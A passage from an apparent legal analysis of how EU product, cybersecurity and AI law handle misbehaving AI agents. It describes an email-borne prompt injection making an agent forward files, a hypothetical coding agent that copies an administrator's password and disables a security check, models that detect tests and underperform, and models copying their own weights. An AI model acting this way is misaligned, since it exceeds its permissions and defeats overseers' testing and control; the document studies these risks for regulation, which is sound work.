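Suppose an outsider emails an agent's user a message with hidden instructions to forward confidential files, and the agent reads the message and obeys. Even the narrow reading covers this case, because there is an attacker. CMS treats this kind of attack, known as indirect prompt injection, as a vulnerability that typically arises when a firm integrates a model into a product, so the firm that built the email agent would have to address it. The requirements on confidentiality, attack surfaces and the integrity of commands all apply.

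The difficulty is the ban on selling a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Prompt injection is well known in the field, and Nolte and colleagues explain that complex models generally cannot resist every kind of adversarial attack. Taken literally, the ban might keep every agent that reads outside text off the market. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026), a law firm's account of the Commission's July guidance, describes some flexibility over timing when a manufacturer discovers a flaw shortly before release. But a manufacturer may not leave a known vulnerability unaddressed merely because of cost, commercial strategy or its own appetite for risk.

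This flexibility suits a flaw that the manufacturer can soon fix, but prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The manufacturer's better argument is that a vulnerability is exploitable only if it can be used "under practical operational conditions". If the agent cannot send files to new addresses without the user's approval, a hidden instruction to do so achieves little. The manufacturer would need to separate outside text from the user's commands as far as possible, restrict the agent's tools, test it regularly against new attacks and update it when they succeed.

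With no attacker involved, the coding agent described earlier copies an administrator's password and switches off a security check to finish a repair by morning. The best fit in Annex I is the integrity requirement, which protects data, programs and configuration against "any manipulation or modification not authorised by the user". Switching off the check modifies a configuration, the user did not authorise it, and the words "any manipulation" apply regardless of who is responsible. The requirement on unauthorised access fits less well because it seems mainly to cover access to the product, whereas here the product gains access to something else. If the repair knocked a stranger's server offline, the duty to minimise harm to other services would also apply. But that duty covers only availability, so it would not help if the agent read or altered the stranger's data.

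A manufacturer could reply that the user authorised the change by granting the agent broad permissions at installation. The requirement for secure default settings weakens this defence, because requesting administrator rights to fix one service is hardly a secure default. The manufacturer should enforce permissions in ordinary software that the agent cannot rewrite, store passwords out of its reach and require a person's approval before any security control is turned off. Nannini and colleagues also place the job of minimising an agent's privileges outside the generative model. Logs would help to reconstruct what happened, but the Act lets users opt out of them.

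None of this requires the manufacturer to change the model's disposition. A product can comply even if its agent tries to get past the barriers every night, as long as the barriers hold. That may be a reasonable result for a cybersecurity law. The same barriers also limit what an outsider can do with a hijacked agent, and this overlap probably matters more in practice than the dispute over definitions. An access token that lets an agent exceed its instructions is also useful to an attacker, so a manufacturer should often remove it even on the narrow reading.

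In the third case, a coding agent quietly writes insecure code, which another company ships in its own product. That company is the manufacturer of the finished product and has the same duties wherever a flaw comes from. Because attackers can exploit the flaw, the company must look for it, fix it and avoid shipping it knowingly. Hans de Vries, ENISA's chief cybersecurity officer, said that AI scanning tools leave companies no reason to be unaware of their vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Raises the Bar on Vulnerability Awareness and Secure-by-Design Software* (2026).

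The Act appears to require much less of the coding agent's own manufacturer. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness "of a product", and the exploitable weakness is in somebody else's product. The agent's own data, permissions and functions may be secure. Its manufacturer must tell users about known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks, so it might have to disclose a known tendency to write unsafe code, but the Act probably requires nothing more.

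The Act also does not ensure that the agent's manufacturer hears about the problem. A company that finds a vulnerability in a third-party component must report it to the component's maker or maintainer. But code that a company generates with a tool is most naturally the company's own, so there may be no one else to notify. Many companies could each fix a similar flaw with no duty to tell the agent's manufacturer, the only party that could see the pattern.

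The cause of the agent's behaviour also matters. If someone had poisoned the training data to make the agent write insecure code, that would be an AI-specific vulnerability of the type Recital 51 mentions. If the same behaviour emerged from ordinary training, there would be no third party, and the narrow reading would exclude it. The developer may be unable to tell which happened.

The hardest case is a model that behaves well in tests and differently in use. The manufacturer must apply "effective and regular tests and reviews" of security, and an authority could argue that a test is not effective if the model can recognise it. That argument is plausible, but it depends on the single word "effective". The condition for sale concerns only *known* exploitable vulnerabilities, and a manufacturer with clean test results knows of none. The Act's third-party procedure might not help either, because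 the outside body examines documents and specimens and carries out tests, which the model might also recognise.

Most of the manufacturer's useful work would therefore come after release. It could compare logs from real use with test results, update its risk assessment when they differ, and keep the product's permissions narrow enough to limit damage from unexpected actions. As soon as it has reason to believe that the product does not comply, it must take corrective measures. But it must be able to identify a requirement that the product breaches, and none of the thirteen specifically prohibits behaving differently when observed. A firm that buys access to someone else's model is in a harder position, because the provider may have replaced the version the firm tested.

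### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act contains some of the missing duties, but under the heading of robustness rather than cybersecurity. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues find that robustness here covers unintentional errors and faults, while cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks by third parties. They call this an artificial split of the Cybersecurity Act's broader concept of cybersecurity. The split also creates an inconsistency, because a system certified under the Cybersecurity Act may count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, even though the term has a different meaning in each law.

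Suppose a firm sells its recruitment agent as software that customers install, so that both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act apply. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the agent counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15 if it meets all of the Cyber Resilience Act's Annex I and its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires. It must still meet Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements. As a rule, the firm follows the AI Act's conformity procedure for both sets of cybersecurity rules.

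This link is some evidence for the narrow reading. If the Cyber Resilience Act already dealt fully with unintended behaviour, it would be odd for Article 12 to exclude robustness. But the legislators kept the Cybersecurity Act's broad definition when they could have copied the AI Act's narrower one. The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act may overlap, with a missing access control counting as a cybersecurity problem under the first and a robustness problem under the second.

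For high-risk systems, the AI Act's robustness requirement may be stricter than its cybersecurity requirement. Nolte and colleagues note that systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but only "resilient" to attacks, perhaps because providers have more control over their own mistakes than over attacks. Whether robustness includes misalignment is less certain. Under the ethics guidelines behind the AI Act, robust systems should "reliably behave as intended while minimizing unintentional and unexpected harm", which describes the goal of alignment quite well. But Article 15 also refers to consistent performance, and the AI Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose. By that definition, an agent that gets the service running by copying a password every time it meets a blocked step is performing consistently.

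*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also finds that the list of vulnerabilities in Article 15 of the AI Act is poorly suited to agents. The AI Act's general risk-management duties partly make up for this, since they cover foreseeable misuse, including misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems.

The larger limitation is that Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, which ordinary coding agents are not. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity protection for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Nolte and colleagues found no explicit robustness duty for these models, although the AI Act regulates their systemic risks in other ways. The Act therefore expressly requires a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool, to withstand its own errors, but has no express equivalent for the frontier model inside it.

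### Standards that are not ready

Technical standards could settle some of these questions in practice. The Commission originally asked for the AI Act's standards by 30 April 2025. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, had not reached public consultation in early 2026. The European standards bodies then planned to let six of the most delayed drafts skip a stage, aiming to finish in the last quarter of 2026.

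The cybersecurity draft is directly relevant to the password-copying agent because it covers where a system should enforce an agent's privileges. Nannini and colleagues also report that it identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. However, security researchers' main catalogues of attacks on agents appeared too late for the drafters to use. Nannini and colleagues cite a report in which The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

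In a separate programme, ETSI, a European standards organisation, is preparing seventeen standards to support the Cyber Resilience Act. They cover particular categories of product, including operating systems, browsers, firewalls and routers. A coding agent fits none of these categories, so its manufacturer would have to work from the general wording of Annex I. A cautious manufacturer might adopt the broad reading and a less cautious competitor the narrow one, and both could sign the same declaration of conformity.

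### Can a certificate keep up with AI?

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, criticizes the Act more radically. He is concerned with AI as a tool for attacking other products, and expressly leaves aside whether the Act suits AI systems that are themselves products. He argues that the Act certifies only that a manufacturer followed a process, not that its product is secure. The process is a good guide to security if finding flaws takes scarce human skill, the manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day of sale, attacks are rare enough to notice, and repairs keep pace with discoveries.

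In his view, AI agents undermine all four assumptions. The Act can handle a larger number of flaws, because manufacturers may set priorities, but not the speed at which AI agents find them. When a new AI tool finds a previously unknown flaw in a camera, the camera can go from secure to exploitable. Its manufacturer has modified nothing, so the camera needs no new conformity assessment and keeps its CE marking.

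There is strong evidence that attackers are exploiting vulnerabilities faster. Mayoral-Vilches cites an analysis of 3,549 vulnerabilities matched with working exploits, in which the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, by the EU institutions' cybersecurity team, CERT-EU, quotes a more recent estimate of minus seven days, which means that attackers now typically use a flaw before a patch exists.

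Mayoral-Vilches proposes continuous conformity, in which a defensive AI agent would keep testing the product against current methods of attack and the certificate would show that the product was protected this way. In his trials, this kind of defence cut an AI attacker's success rate from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a robotic lawn mower. His company, Alias Robotics, works on such systems, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal.

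The trials are also weaker evidence against the Act than he suggests. He describes the undefended robots as conformant, but every humanoid in the fleet shared the same built-in encryption keys, and the mower had a service that required no authentication. Annex I requires appropriate access controls and state-of-the-art protection of data, so the two robots probably did not comply. The trials show that the defence works against the attacks tested, but not that a product meeting the Act's requirements would have failed.

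The best reply to *Certifying Ghosts* is that the manufacturer must maintain conformity throughout the support period. It must update its risk assessment, test the product, handle new vulnerabilities and correct any non-compliance. Freshfields describes ENISA's practical guidance as continuous triage, in which the manufacturer decides whether to fix, mitigate, defer or temporarily accept each vulnerability, and records its reasons. These duties also become more demanding as technology improves, without any amendment to the Act, because a manufacturer that doesn't use AI tools will struggle to call its tests "effective" as those tools make flaws easier to find.

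This reply answers the objection that the certificate describes the product at only one moment, but not the objection about speed. Even a diligent manufacturer cannot patch a flaw in time if attackers find it first, and a buyer cannot tell from the CE marking whether the manufacturer is keeping up. The reply is also less useful for misalignment, because most of the continuing duties concern vulnerabilities. For a model that misbehaves without an attacker, those duties require the manufacturer to keep repairing the barriers around the model, but largely leave the model's own behaviour to its developer's judgement.

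## Can a market surveillance authority order a dangerous model off the market?

A market surveillance authority can overrule the developer's judgement. It can investigate a product, order changes to it and ban it if the developer doesn't make them. These powers are wide enough to remove from the market a misbehaving agent that consumers install as an app. But they are hard to use, because the authority must show a kind of risk that the law recognises, with evidence that is difficult to collect from a model. The AI Act gives the AI Office the main enforcement role for general-purpose models themselves.

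### What an authority can demand and order

Most of the powers come from the European Union's Market Surveillance Regulation. Member states must give their authorities these powers, though a state may require a court's approval before an authority uses one. An authority can open an investigation on its own initiative, demand technical documents, enter business premises and inspect without notice. It can also ask a company which of its other products have the same technical characteristics, buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them.

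These powers suit physical products better than models that run in the cloud. A laboratory can buy a smart lock and dismantle it, but when it buys a chatbot app it gets only the part that runs on the phone, so it can send the model questions but can't examine its internal workings. The Regulation gives authorities access to "embedded software" when they need it to assess compliance, which suggests software inside a device. Article 53 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and gives authorities access to the data they need to assess a product's design and development, including internal documents. That would presumably include a developer's own test results, but it is unclear whether it includes the model's weights.

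Covert purchases may be more useful for AI than lawmakers expected. Authorities usually buy products covertly so that the manufacturer cannot supply a specially prepared sample. When the product is an AI agent, using it for ordinary errands through an ordinary consumer account also gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

If a product breaches the applicable law or is liable to compromise its users' health or safety, the authority must require the company to act within a set period. The company may have to add warnings, meet conditions before supplying the product again, withdraw it or recall it. The authority can also require "destroying the product or otherwise rendering it inoperable". If the company does not comply, the authority must ensure that the product is restricted, banned, withdrawn or recalled. If nothing else would eliminate a serious risk, the authority can order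 a website to remove content about the product and, if the site refuses, have access to the site restricted.

A product presents a "serious risk" if the probability and severity of harm together call for rapid intervention, even if the effects are not immediate. A very large harm such as loss of control can therefore qualify in principle even if it is unlikely. However, the authority must base its decision on an assessment of how likely the hazard is, and there is no agreed way to estimate the likelihood of loss of control. The authority also cannot treat a product as a serious risk just because a competitor's product is safer. Finally, the risk must be to an interest that the applicable product law protects, so the authority still depends on another law for its grounds.

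### Dangerous products that comply with the Cyber Resilience Act

From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act adds a procedure for products with a "significant cybersecurity risk". Under Article 54, an authority with sufficient reason to suspect such a risk must evaluate the product against all the Act's requirements. If the product fails, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a reasonable period. Manufacturers must cooperate on measures to eliminate the risk, and those that refuse face a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

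An authority may find no breach in a model that behaves well in tests and badly in use, since no requirement specifically prohibits that. Article 57 covers products that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. After an evaluation, the authority must order measures if the product presents a significant cybersecurity risk "as well as" a risk to people's health or safety, to compliance with laws protecting fundamental rights, to the services of essential entities such as large energy suppliers, or to "other aspects of public interest protection".

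Some of these terms could be read broadly. "Health or safety of persons" includes third parties, whereas the General Product Safety Regulation concerns consumers. The Act does not define "public interest". An authority could plausibly argue that the public has an interest in being able to stop software that acts on its own, and that an agent that evades oversight threatens this interest. Courts might want a closer link to a recognised interest such as public security, which the Market Surveillance Regulation names.

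But a broad reading of "public interest" helps only if there is also a significant cybersecurity risk. The Act defines this as a risk that, based on its technical characteristics, is highly likely to lead to an incident that could have a severe negative impact. An incident compromises data or services, with or without an attacker. So the incident must be likely, but the severe impact need only be possible.

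An agent that regularly uses passwords it was never given could meet Article 57's test, even if most of the break-ins do little damage. A chatbot that draws a lonely user into a delusion would not, because it threatens the user's health without compromising any data or service. A model that could sabotage computer networks on a large scale would probably fail the test too if the chance of that happening were tiny. Article 57 is therefore better suited to frequent, small-scale misalignment than to the rare catastrophes that worry many safety researchers most.

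### What counts as an unsafe consumer product?

If a chatbot harms people without compromising data, the authority has to treat it as an unsafe consumer product. Under the European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, a product is dangerous unless its normal or reasonably foreseeable use presents no risk, or only minimal risks that are acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection. Lawyers can dispute whether the Regulation covers standalone software, but it covers household robots with a model inside. Toys have their own safety law, but the Regulation's safety test applies to risks that the toy law leaves out.

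Article 6 lists factors for judging a product's safety, and several suit AI. One is the effect of separate items that "determine, change or complete" how the product works, which describes a toy's cloud model well. Another is the risk to vulnerable consumers, including children. A third, which applies "when required by the nature of the product", is the product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities".

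The words "evolving" and "learning" fit a companion robot that adapts to its owner after sale. Aonghus Heatley of the law firm Fieldfisher told Compliance Week that companies need to assess safety over a product's entire lifespan, including updates. "Predictive" also fits a model whose weights never change, because the model still predicts what its user wants, and an agent may act on that prediction. An authority can therefore consider how often an unchanged agent guesses wrongly or goes beyond its instructions, but Article 6 includes no method for measuring this and no limit on how often it may happen.

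The harm must also be to health or safety. Compliance Week reports that assessments will need to cover mental health, so the Regulation covers a companion robot that encourages self-harm. It also covers a household robot that gives its owner the wrong dose of medicine. It does not cover an agent that empties a savings account or publishes private letters, unless the authority can show an effect on someone's health. The Regulation also requires everyone applying it to take account of the precautionary principle, which supports acting before the evidence is complete but does not make financial loss a safety risk.

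### From a complaint to an EU-wide ban

Suppose that in spring 2028 a woman in Germany complains about an assistant app on her laptop. The developer released the app in January, and she allowed it to read her email and pay household bills. Although nobody hacked it, the app has three times used passwords saved in her browser to log in to accounts she never connected, and it once changed the security settings on her bank account.

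She might well complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator, which became the country's complaints point and a market surveillance authority for the AI Act on 29 July 2026 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Because the app is not a high-risk AI system, the case would go to Germany's authority for the Cyber Resilience Act, most likely the Federal Office for Information Security. If the app were high-risk, the AI Act authority would also enforce the Cyber Resilience Act against it.

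To show a significant cybersecurity risk, the authority needs evidence beyond a single complaint that the agent is likely to repeat the behaviour and that the result could be severe. It could look for similar complaints, buy subscriptions under a cover identity, set up laptops with dummy accounts and give the agent the same errands hundreds of times. It would also ask the developer for logs, the risk assessment and internal test results. If these were in Ireland and the German authority could not obtain them, it could ask its Irish counterpart, which would normally have to supply the relevant information within 30 days. ENISA could help with the technical analysis.

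The developer has two obvious defences. It can argue that the woman authorised the logins by granting broad access when she installed the app, though an authority could reply that such access is not a secure default. It can also argue that it replaced the model in March, so the agent at issue no longer exists. The second defence is harder to answer, because the authority may have to repeat its tests on the new model, and the developer may replace that one too.

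The authority would probably order changes to the product before it considered a ban. It could require the developer to block the agent's access to saved passwords and to make the agent ask for the user's approval before changing any security setting. Article 54 requires the developer to correct every affected product it has supplied in the EU, so a cooperative developer would fix the problem in all member states at this stage. If the developer refuses, the authority must impose a provisional ban or other restriction in Germany and notify the Commission and the other member states.

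| Step | Time limit in law | Time in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and evaluation | "Without undue delay" | 3 months (assumed) |
| Developer's chance to respond | At least 10 working days, unless the case is urgent | 2 weeks |
| Correction by the developer | A reasonable period set by the authority | 1 month (assumed) |
| Other member states and the Commission may object | 3 months after notification | 3 months |
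| Commission decides, if there is an objection | 9 months after notification | 9 months, including the 3 above |

On these assumptions, the German ban would begin after about four and a half months. If nobody objected, the measure would count as justified after seven and a half months, and authorities throughout the EU would have to restrict the app. If anyone did, the Commission could take until month 13 or 14 to decide, not counting any court appeal. A frontier developer may release several new models in that time.

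In an emergency, an authority can act first and hear the company afterwards. If the risk is serious, the authority must notify other countries through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products. It has up to four working days after taking the measure to do so, and the Commission has four more to check the alert and pass it on. Once one authority has decided that a product is non-compliant or dangerous, other authorities start by presuming that it is, although the alert itself is not a ban.

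The Commission can also impose EU-wide measures. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, it may do so when the internal market needs immediate protection and national authorities have not taken effective measures. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, it may act against a group of products that present a serious risk, such as all household robots that use a particular model, if weaker procedures would not be enough.

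### What would a recall mean for a model?

What a recall or a withdrawal can achieve for AI depends on who holds a copy of the model.

A developer that hosts a model can switch it off or restore an earlier version within minutes, and its users have nothing to return. Legally, this looks more like a ban on further supply than a recall. An order under the Cyber Resilience Act may cover only the model's use through an installed app. The developer could then leave the same model running on its website, which the Act does not cover.

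Switching off a hosted model would also disable other companies' products. Authorities must act proportionately, so they would probably restrict particular functions first. If the product at fault is a travel company's booking app, the order would go to the travel company, and the authority could take the app off the market while the same model continued to run in many others. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, an authority can ask the manufacturer of a dangerous product which of its other products contain the same component. But a manufacturer that licensed the model is unlikely to know who else has licensed it.

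An authority could require the developer of an installed app to remove it from app stores, which would stop new downloads but leave existing copies in place. The developer can disable those copies by cutting off access if the model runs in the cloud, but needs to send out an update if it runs on the user's device, and a user who stays offline can keep the old version.

If the General Product Safety Regulation applies, the company must also notify every affected customer it can identify, which is easier when customers have user accounts. The notice must not play down the danger by calling the recall "voluntary" or "precautionary". The company must normally let consumers choose between at least two of three remedies, namely repair, replacement and a refund. A software update can count as a repair if consumers can install it easily and safely. The refund must at least equal the price paid, so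 the minimum refund for a free app is zero.

Nobody can in practice recall model weights that people have already downloaded. If product law covers the weights at all, an authority could order the developer to stop distributing them and, in a serious case, make a hosting site take down the page. It could also act against businesses that sell products built on the weights. It could not retrieve copies from private computers or from outside the EU, and it might struggle to recognise a modified version under another name. An order is most useful before the weights are published, but for most products the manufacturer assesses its own compliance and can release them without an authority's approval.

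### AI toys and Safety Gate

Toys are the AI products most likely to attract a product-safety order, because they are clearly consumer products and children use them. So far, companies have often acted before authorities did. According to the OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), the company behind a teddy bear that used OpenAI's GPT-4o suspended sales and began a safety review after the bear explained, among other things, how to light matches.

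A year later, Amazon removed a number of AI chatbot toys from its website (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). More than 150 organisations and experts had asked Amazon and eBay to remove such toys. Amazon said brands must now get its approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Fairplay, one of the groups behind the campaign, said a few toys had "slipped through the cracks" and that AI companions for adults were still on sale. Amazon's approval rule is stricter than anything a market surveillance authority normally applies before a sale, but it is a company policy that Amazon can change at any time.

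The UK government began investigating a toy bunny in November 2026 after it gave sexualised answers to questions (Mortimer, 2026, *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*). The bunny was marketed for toddlers and was one of at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. Later that month, 52 MPs and members of the House of Lords called for such toys to be taken off sale until proven safe (Mortimer, 2026, *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*). This would reverse the usual approach in product law, where the manufacturer vouches for its product and an authority must find a problem before removing it.

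The EU's Safety Gate carried a record 4,671 alerts in 2025, up 13% on the previous year, according to the European Commission's *Increased action against dangerous products in the EU in 2025* (2026). Cosmetics and toys made up over half. Yet no published alert appears to concern what an AI toy said to a child.

STC's *Recall Summary* (2026), a list of toy alerts from June 2026, includes a French alert about a soft toy with weak seams that could let a small child pull out the stuffing and choke. An online marketplace removed the listing. An inspector can test a seam against a European toy standard, EN 71-1, but it is much less clear how to test a conversation. A missing alert does not prove that authorities did nothing, since they may persuade a company informally or use another law, as in the Commission's investigation of Grok under the Digital Services Act.

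### Who would test the model?

German figures show what market surveillance usually involves. In 2025 the Bundesnetzagentur checked 2,131 types of device in German shops, issuing 684 requests to fix defects and 23 sales bans (*Statistik Marktüberwachung 2025*, 2026). It checked paperwork and markings, and in some cases took measurements. Across all its market surveillance that year, it found significant deficiencies affecting 7.7 million items of electronic equipment (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The formal defects included missing CE markings, which an inspector can spot in seconds. Investigating the assistant app might take weeks of experiments.

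The German bill for implementing the AI Act, published by the Bundestag, estimates the annual cost of the agency's new tasks at €3.678 million for staff, €1.137 million for other direct costs and €1.416 million for overheads, or about €6.2 million in total. If each post costs €90,000, the staff budget pays for roughly 40 people to handle the agency's whole workload under the AI Act. The estimate does not cover work under the Cyber Resilience Act. Forty people can process complaints and check documents, but testing frontier agents in realistic conditions needs specialists whom AI companies also want to hire, usually for much more money.

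Officials also have little guidance on how to do the work. In early 2026, Nannini and colleagues found that the AI Office had published nothing specifically on AI agents, and that the AI Act's official help desk called its thinking on them "only preliminary".

Authorities could pool their resources. The Commission can designate EU testing facilities for products that national laboratories are not equipped to test, and authorities can carry out joint checks. They can also use evidence gathered in another member state without further formalities. Pooling makes particular sense for a hosted model, because a developer often runs the same version for customers in every member state. One well-equipped laboratory could test it for all 27, but would have to repeat the tests when the developer changed the model.

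## What do AI-specific rules require that general product law does not?

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test the models' own tendencies as well as the safeguards around them. Developers must look for signs that people could lose control of a model, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and report their reasoning to the AI Office. None of the general product-safety or cybersecurity laws expressly requires this.

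### Which models have systemic risk?

The Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations as the technology develops, and a provider can argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding it, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. The criteria for designating other models, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, include a model's number of users, level of autonomy and access to tools. The autonomy and tool criteria would help the Commission designate a small model that works unusually well as an agent.

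Computing power is useful as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But better training methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing power, and as computing gets cheaper, unremarkable models will cross a fixed threshold. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the systemic-risk duties. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, they doubted that the threshold would keep working.

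### Four duties and a voluntary code

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the four duties of these providers. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against security threats. The article does not name misalignment, although Recital 110 mentions problems of control related to alignment with human intent.

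Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) for the AI Office. It details the duties in Article 55 through ten commitments on safety and security. A provider may decline to sign the Code, but it still has these duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

The Code serves roughly the same purpose as a harmonised standard, but following it creates no presumption of compliance. Providers may rely on it only until a harmonised standard is published.

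### How the Code treats loss of control

Every signatory of the Code must assess at least these four risks: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.

To assess these risks, signatories consider a model's capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do). The capabilities include evading human oversight, planning far ahead, replicating itself, automating AI research and recognising when it is being evaluated. The propensities include "misalignment with human intent", power-seeking, harmful resistance to changes in its goals, collusion with other AI systems, and "lawlessness", which covers acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have. The coding agent that copied an administrator's password shows misalignment and arguably lawlessness.

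For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate may be purely qualitative, such as "unlikely" and "high impact". This allows signatories to assess loss of control, for which nobody has reliable statistics, but qualitative estimates are hard to check.

The Code directly addresses models that behave well because they have recognised a test, the case that the Cyber Resilience Act handles worst. The Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately under-performs. Signatories must use testing techniques that minimise this risk, and the results must be a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. They can demonstrate this by, for example, documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. Testers must have adequate access to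 the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the signatory can already treat as safe or the signatory cannot find anyone qualified.

The model may still deceive its testers, but a developer that relied on test results that showed no problems, without considering whether the model had recognised the tests, would break a specific commitment. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an authority would have to infer the same duty from the word "effective".

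### When must the developer test, and what follows?

During development, signatories run light, often automated tests at trigger points they choose, such as after a certain amount of training. They carry out the full assessment before the model goes on the market, and must repeat it if they have reasonable grounds to believe their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because the model's propensities have changed, it has gained new tools, or a similar model has been involved in a near miss.

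If the developer itself makes such a change to a released model, it must finish the new assessment before supplying the changed version. An upgrade that makes a model more likely to get around blocked steps would need a new assessment if the change in behaviour was material. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the same upgrade might count as a routine update.

A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, or withdraw or recall it, as necessary, and then repeat the assessment. This constrains the signatory on paper, but the signatory itself decides what is acceptable. For loss of control, it must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also refer to propensities.

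Focusing on capabilities is sensible because they are easier to measure, and because a model that cannot evade oversight will not do so, however strong its tendency. But once a model has the ability, its tendencies matter a great deal, and the Code sets no limit on them. A developer could define its tiers entirely by what the model can do and only monitor a growing tendency to evade oversight.

The AI Office receives the signatory's report on the model but does not approve the release. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it first submits an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The public may therefore be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the complete test results.

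### Models as insider threats

The Code's security rules require signatories to protect unreleased weights against theft. They count AI models among the possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Signatories must reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights out of secure storage, for example by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its code can reach. Because the Code lists the model itself as a possible threat, it avoids the argument over whether a cyber threat needs an outside attacker.

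Incident reporting is less well suited to misalignment because it depends on harm. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act's definition covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

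The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model's copying of its own weights, and sets deadlines for a first report. They run from the day the provider learns of its model's involvement:

- Two days for disruption of critical infrastructure
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- Ten days for a death
- Fifteen days for the other serious harms

The password-copying agent got its user's service running by morning. If nobody suffered serious harm and the security lapse was minor, the Code would not require its developer to report the episode separately. The episode might still count as a near miss, meaning that a serious incident could have happened but did not, and a near miss can oblige the developer to revisit its assessment. The AI Office might learn of the episode only from the model's next updated report. For a developer's most capable models, these updates are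 normally due at least every six months.

### Do the duties apply before release?

Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, and the Code covers the model's whole lifecycle. But the legal duties depend on the provider placing the model on the EU market, and the Act excludes most research and testing before then.

The European Commission reads "placing on the market" broadly. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) counts a model as placed on the market if the provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. On this reading, a developer that uses a frontier agent in its Paris office has all the duties in Article 55, even if it never sells the model.

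This reading rests on a recital, so a developer could contest it. Also, putting a system into service for one's own use counts only if the use is "in the Union", so a company that runs an unreleased model solely in California stays outside the Act. Since many frontier developers are American, this geographical limit may matter more than the dispute over the recital.

Signatories have promised to assess their models throughout development, wherever that development takes place. But the Commission can fine a provider only for infringing the Act or failing to cooperate with the Commission. If the Act does not yet apply to a model, the Commission probably cannot fine a signatory for breaking its promise about that model.

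### What the AI Office can do about a model

Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand information, run its own evaluation of a model and fine the model's provider, as Help Net Security reported.

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a model's provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation. If the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk, it can ask the provider to mitigate that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

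The wording oddly omits Article 55 from the first kind of measure, so the Commission cannot use that power to demand better testing for loss of control. It also appears to require an evaluation before the Commission can request a safeguard, but not before it can request a recall, which is far more drastic. In practice, a court would probably expect strong evidence for a recall, because any measure must be "necessary and appropriate".

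The Commission "requests" these measures, whereas a market surveillance authority must impose a ban if a company ignores its order. But under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to withholding information, refusing access for an evaluation, and infringing the Act. The Commission can therefore fine a provider for poor risk assessment under Article 55 without first requesting a measure.

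### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, kept the duties for general-purpose models but postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A provider that lawfully supplies even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep supplying that type afterwards without complying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This helps makers of stable products more than agent makers, who often replace the underlying model.

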